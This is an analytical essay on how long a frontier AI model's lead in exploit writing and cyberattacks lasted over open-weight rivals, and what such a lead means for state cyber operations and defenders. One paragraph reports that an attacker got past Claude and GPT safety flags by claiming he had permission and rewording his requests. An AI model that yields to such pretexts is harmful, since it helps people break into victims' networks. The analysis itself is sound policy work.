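GPT-5.5 at first looked closer to Mythos Preview than it was. Anthropic let some evaluators test an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that went to Anthropic's partners on April 7 was much stronger. Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference.

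GPT-5.6 Sol had probably passed Mythos Preview at writing exploits by June 26, though this date depends on figures that AI developers published themselves. The software developer who blogs as jyn gives GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent on *ExploitBench* and notes that Z.ai and OpenAI disagree about the exact numbers. Z.ai reported 78.0 for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview at this kind of work. Because OpenAI is also American, the US lead over China was unaffected.

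GLM-5.3 ended part of that lead, but it is less certain that it matched Mythos Preview than the scores first suggest. If Mythos 5 scores 78.0 percent on *ExploitBench* in Z.ai's set-up and is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview might score well above GLM-5.3's 54.4 percent there. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview the same way and found almost equal success rates. By September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

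Mythos 5's lead over GLM-5.3 grows when both models have longer to work. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in a test of exploit writing when it had two hours and 130 when it had six. Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. A state attacking valuable targets would pay for the longer runs, so for its purposes the lead may have lasted longer than the success rate per attempt implies.

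Some of the lead over open-weight models probably remains. "Cooling Tower", AISI's second range, simulates industrial control equipment. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs, when every other model had failed all ten. AISI has published no comparable success by an open-weight model. On Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent. Irregular reported only that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Even if GLM-5.3 never failed on those three, it would have completed only 23 percent of its runs, assuming the scenarios were of similar difficulty. By late November, the lead in whole attacks had lasted more than seven months.

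Mythos Preview may never have had much of a lead in finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations and found that they were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, they got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms, because other AI tools had already been used on the code. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

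Mythos Preview's lead therefore lasted almost no time in finding flaws, a little over four months in writing exploits, and more than seven months in whole attacks. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* a forecast by Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Counted from April 7, that range runs from early September to early November. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in writing exploits a few weeks before the range began, but no open-weight model is known to have matched it in whole attacks by early November.

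### From a published lag to a usable period

The exclusive period runs from the day one state could first use the stronger model to the day its rival could first use an equivalent. Let T be the date on which the leader announced its model and H the time its government had already been able to use it. Let D be the date on which the follower announced its own model and R the time the rival government had already been able to use that one. Then

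exclusive period = (D − R) − (T − H) = L + H − R

where L = D − T is the published lag.

For exploit writing with Mythos Preview, L is the 129 days between April 7 and August 14. Anthropic's staff had a version of the model starting on February 24, so H is at most 42 days. Nobody outside Z.ai and the Chinese government knows R. If R was 30 days, the exclusive period was at most 141 days, or 4.6 months.

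That figure assumes that American officials could use the model as soon as Anthropic's staff could, but there is no evidence of this. Government organisations tested it before April 7, but testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from using it against a foreign network. If the intelligence agencies started only on April 7, the exclusive period was 99 days, a little over three months. H can be negative if a government gets a model later than the developer's customers do. The Trump administration was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic in those months, so such a delay is plausible.

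R is just as uncertain, since a Chinese company could have a strong model that it never publishes. In late June, Axios reported that the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos, though only the company has made this claim. If the claim were true, the exclusive period in the relevant skills could have ended after about two and a half months, and no evaluator of open-weight models would have noticed.

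The state also needs time to turn the ability into an operation. Subtracting that preparation time, P, gives the usable period:

usable period = exclusive period − P

P includes only the work that remains after the ability exists. A state that has spent years getting into its rival's networks has done most of the work before then.

### How long preparation takes

Writing the exploit is one of the faster steps, even for people. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and found that people took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw. A model that writes exploits in hours saves about three weeks per exploit, a small part of an operation that lasts months.

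The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid shows what else takes time. In the spring, attackers whom Western governments later identified as Russian military intelligence sent infected emails to staff of the regional power companies. Over at least six months they collected passwords, learned how the operators controlled the substations, and prepared malicious software for the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms. On December 23 they cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours by sending crews to operate the switches by hand.

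A disabling strike would probably take longer than six months to prepare. The attackers hit three regional companies that were less well defended than a major military, and caused only a short outage. Someone planning to cripple a large country's forces would have to repeat such work across many networks, keep all of it secret, and launch all the attacks at once.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer gives a reason why such operations are slow. Cyber operations work by secretly turning a victim's own systems against it, and he argues that an attacker who gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose in the other two. He examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and found that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of each. For example, the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread within hours and did enormous damage, but the attackers lacked the control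 to keep it inside Ukraine, and it hit companies around the world, some of them Russian.

A strong AI model could loosen this trade-off by studying a thousand machines at once or testing a payload against many simulated copies of the target, which would let its operators move faster without being more careless. But results from cyber ranges exaggerate how much time this would save. AISI estimates that a human expert could finish the range "The Last Ones" in about 20 hours, while real campaigns by skilled people take months. The difference comes from work the range leaves out, such as waiting for someone to open an email, avoiding notice, and learning what a particular piece of equipment does when it fails. Finishing the range in a day therefore doesn't show that a model could prepare a real attack that quickly.

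Access gained beforehand shortens preparation far more. In February 2024 the US cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a group working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some American organisations' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies judged that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis. If a state with such access acquired a much better model, it would mostly need to write new tools for networks it already knew. That might take only a few weeks, roughly Ablon and Bogart's figure for one exploit.

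Access to a system doesn't last indefinitely. Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons lose their ability to cause harm faster than other weapons. A repaired flaw or a replaced server can make one useless, and using it shows the defender what to repair. How fast this happens depends on the flaw, the kind of access, and the skill of both sides. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits and the flaws behind them survive for 6.9 years on average, longer than many people expect.

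That average comes from a time when people looked for flaws by hand. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. A state that collects secret flaws in April now has to expect others to find a good share of them by autumn, including its rival if the rival searches its own systems with a model like GLM-5.3.

### Four scenarios

The table applies the formula to four cases. The last two columns show how many usable months remain for a state that already has access to the right networks and needs one month to prepare, and for a state that starts from nothing and needs six. Both preparation times are assumptions, although the Ukrainian attack and the exploit study suggest their rough size.

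| Case | Published lag (L) | Leader's private use (H) | Rival's private use (R) | Exclusive period | Usable, access in place | Usable, starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 (measured) | 1 (measured) | 2 (assumed) | 3 | 2 | None |
| Middle | 5.5 (measured) | 1.5 (measured) | 1 (assumed) | 6 | 5 | None |
| Long | 11 (projected) | 1.5 (measured) | 0.5 (assumed) | 12 | 11 | 6 |
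| Theft | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | 1.5 (assumed) | 0.5 | None |

All figures are in months. The short case uses CAISI's lag for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and the minimum time OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra before release. The middle case uses the midpoint of AISI's four to seven months and, rounded up, Anthropic's 42 days with Mythos Preview. These private periods measure how long the companies had their models, so every case also assumes that the government had access from the same day.

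The long case assumes a lead of 11 months, which is what Epoch AI's trend implies if the follower never catches up with the jump itself. GLM-5.3 has already disproved that projection for exploit writing, at least by Anthropic's tests, so it is plausible only for whole attacks. In the theft case, a spy copies the weights a month after the developer first has the model working, and the rival needs two weeks to get it running. The leader would still believe it was in one of the other three cases.

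In the short and middle cases, a state that starts from nothing has no usable time. If AI halved the six months of preparation, it would have three months in the middle case and still none in the short case. Preparation time therefore matters more than any plausible error in the measured lag. A state that already has access could gain more from a four-month lead than a state without access could from a six-month lead.

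This favours states that already run large intelligence services. It also makes it less likely that a lead would leave a rival defenceless. The Chinese access that the American agencies described was years old by 2024, and some of it may remain. A Chinese government four months behind in AI could still use that access, with older tools and human operators, to respond to an American attack.

A state could also use its months of sole advantage to break into as many networks as possible, hide there, and decide later whether to strike. That access could outlast its lead in AI. But it would no longer have a sole advantage when it acted, because by then the rival could use a comparable model both to attack and to look for intruders in its own networks. This plan suits espionage better than a disabling first strike, which is meant to leave the victim unable to reply.

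### What a month of lead is worth

The lead in months also has to be converted into a difference in ability by reversing the time-horizon formula. If task length doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its follower can.

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI's older estimate has it, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks 1.4 times as long as its rivals can, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long. If the length doubles every four months, slightly faster than AISI estimated in February 2026, the same leads give factors of 2 and 3.4.

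The leader's advantage can therefore grow even while the published lag stays constant. If a follower stayed four months behind while the doubling time fell from eight months to four, the leader would go from handling tasks 1.4 times as long as the follower's to handling tasks twice as long. Even with a steady doubling time, the gap grows in hours. Suppose the leader can handle four-hour tasks and the follower two-hour ones, and both double every four months. A year later they are at 32 hours and 16, so the gap has grown from two hours to 16.

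If an operation requires a model that can work through 30-hour tasks, the leader can carry it out four months before the follower, however steep the curve is. The steepness matters when the target defends itself with AI, because an attacker that can plan 3.4 times as far ahead might get past a defending model limited to two-hour tasks that would otherwise stop it. Nobody has measured how much defence a given ratio overcomes, so the conversion shows the size of the gap but not its effect on a real network.

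The figures change greatly if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader's progress became ten times faster, so that task length doubled every 12 days. A rival four months behind, still moving at the old pace, would need four months to reach the point where the leader had sped up. By then the leader's task length would have doubled ten more times, making it about a thousand times as long as it was at that point. Shortages of chips or of hard test tasks would probably slow the growth well before that, but this is the arithmetic behind the claim that a few months could decide a contest.

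### How long a lead each argument needs

Tom Uren and Joshua Saxe both argue that restricting the strongest models is already pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had little skill and gave vague instructions, and the models did most of the technical work. He told them he had permission to test the companies' defences. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each one by rewording the request. Uren thinks a downloadable model could now do the same job, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on security instead.

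Uren's argument holds if the goal is to keep the ability from criminals permanently, which no finite lead can do. It does little to settle whether a delay of some months is worth having. The case in Addis Ababa also concerns ordinary companies with ordinary weaknesses, targets on which open-weight models had already caught up. He published the argument in June, before GLM-5.3 strengthened his case on exploit writing as well.

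In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he believes monitoring held many attackers back, because a criminal who used a closed model left records of his targets and methods with the developer. GLM-5.2 removed that risk of exposure, since a group with eight high-end graphics processors could run it in private. He therefore wants defenders to get the strongest models quickly, even if some attackers then get them too. He also expects a black market in private access to open-weight models.

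Saxe relies partly on users who found GLM-5.2 nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's tests did not confirm this for hacking. Attackers also seem slower to benefit than he feared. Jason Baker, of the security firm GuidePoint Security, told Axios that many of the AI-written malicious programs researchers had found in real use "just aren't that good right now". He thought most criminals lacked the skill to use these models at scale. That may change quickly, but it suggests that the danger starts when a model is openly released and takes time to develop fully.

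Nikhil Ravi of Vals AI, which ran simulated attacks on corporate networks in November, says open-weight models are starting to catch up with those restricted to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that limits on access may therefore work less well than developers hoped. The low price of open-weight models also gives defenders a reason to choose them, which narrows the gap between the models attackers and defenders use.

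AISI describes the lag as "a short window" in which defenders can prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges organisations to use the time. The lead helps only if it is longer than defenders need to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Browser makers can do that in weeks, so four months is plenty for them, but it may be useless to a power company whose control computers run software that its maker no longer updates.

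jyn makes this point most forcefully. Finding flaws has become cheap, and the hard part is installing the repairs, because critical systems often need someone to visit in person or a carefully planned, gradual rollout that avoids downtime. jyn expects an open-weight model at the level of GPT-6 Astra within a year of September 2026, and treats that year as the time left. By jyn's own estimate, though, Z.ai's models trail the American ones by three to six months, which would put such a model between December 2026 and March 2027. Tang Jie's public expectation is similar. He said that Z.ai would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, about six and a half months after Fable 5 went on sale. Defenders who plan for a full year may be planning for twice the time they have.

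In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that had automated AI research could pull far ahead of a rival only months behind. By the arithmetic above, a four-month lead would be enough for that, but only if the resulting speedup in research were large and the rival didn't share in it. Neither condition held in 2026. The leading American developers had better tools for their own research, but CAISI still measured GLM-5.3 as about four months behind, no further than GLM-5.2 had been.

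Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect a rival to interfere before the lead becomes decisive. They describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage the data centres or training runs of any state that seemed close to dominance. Sabotage would end the exclusive period even if the rival had not caught up.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a disabling strike, which nobody could rehearse on the real target, apply however long the lead is. More months would give an attacker time to find more flaws and map more networks, but would not help it learn about systems it can't reach or orders that exist only on paper. British missile submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

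A nuclear state that feared attacks on its networks could also respond before its AI companies caught up. It could send more submarines to sea, prepare backup communication links that don't depend on computers, or give commanders authority to act if they lost contact. Giving commanders that authority raises the chance of an accidental launch, so even a lead too short to win a war could increase the risk of one.
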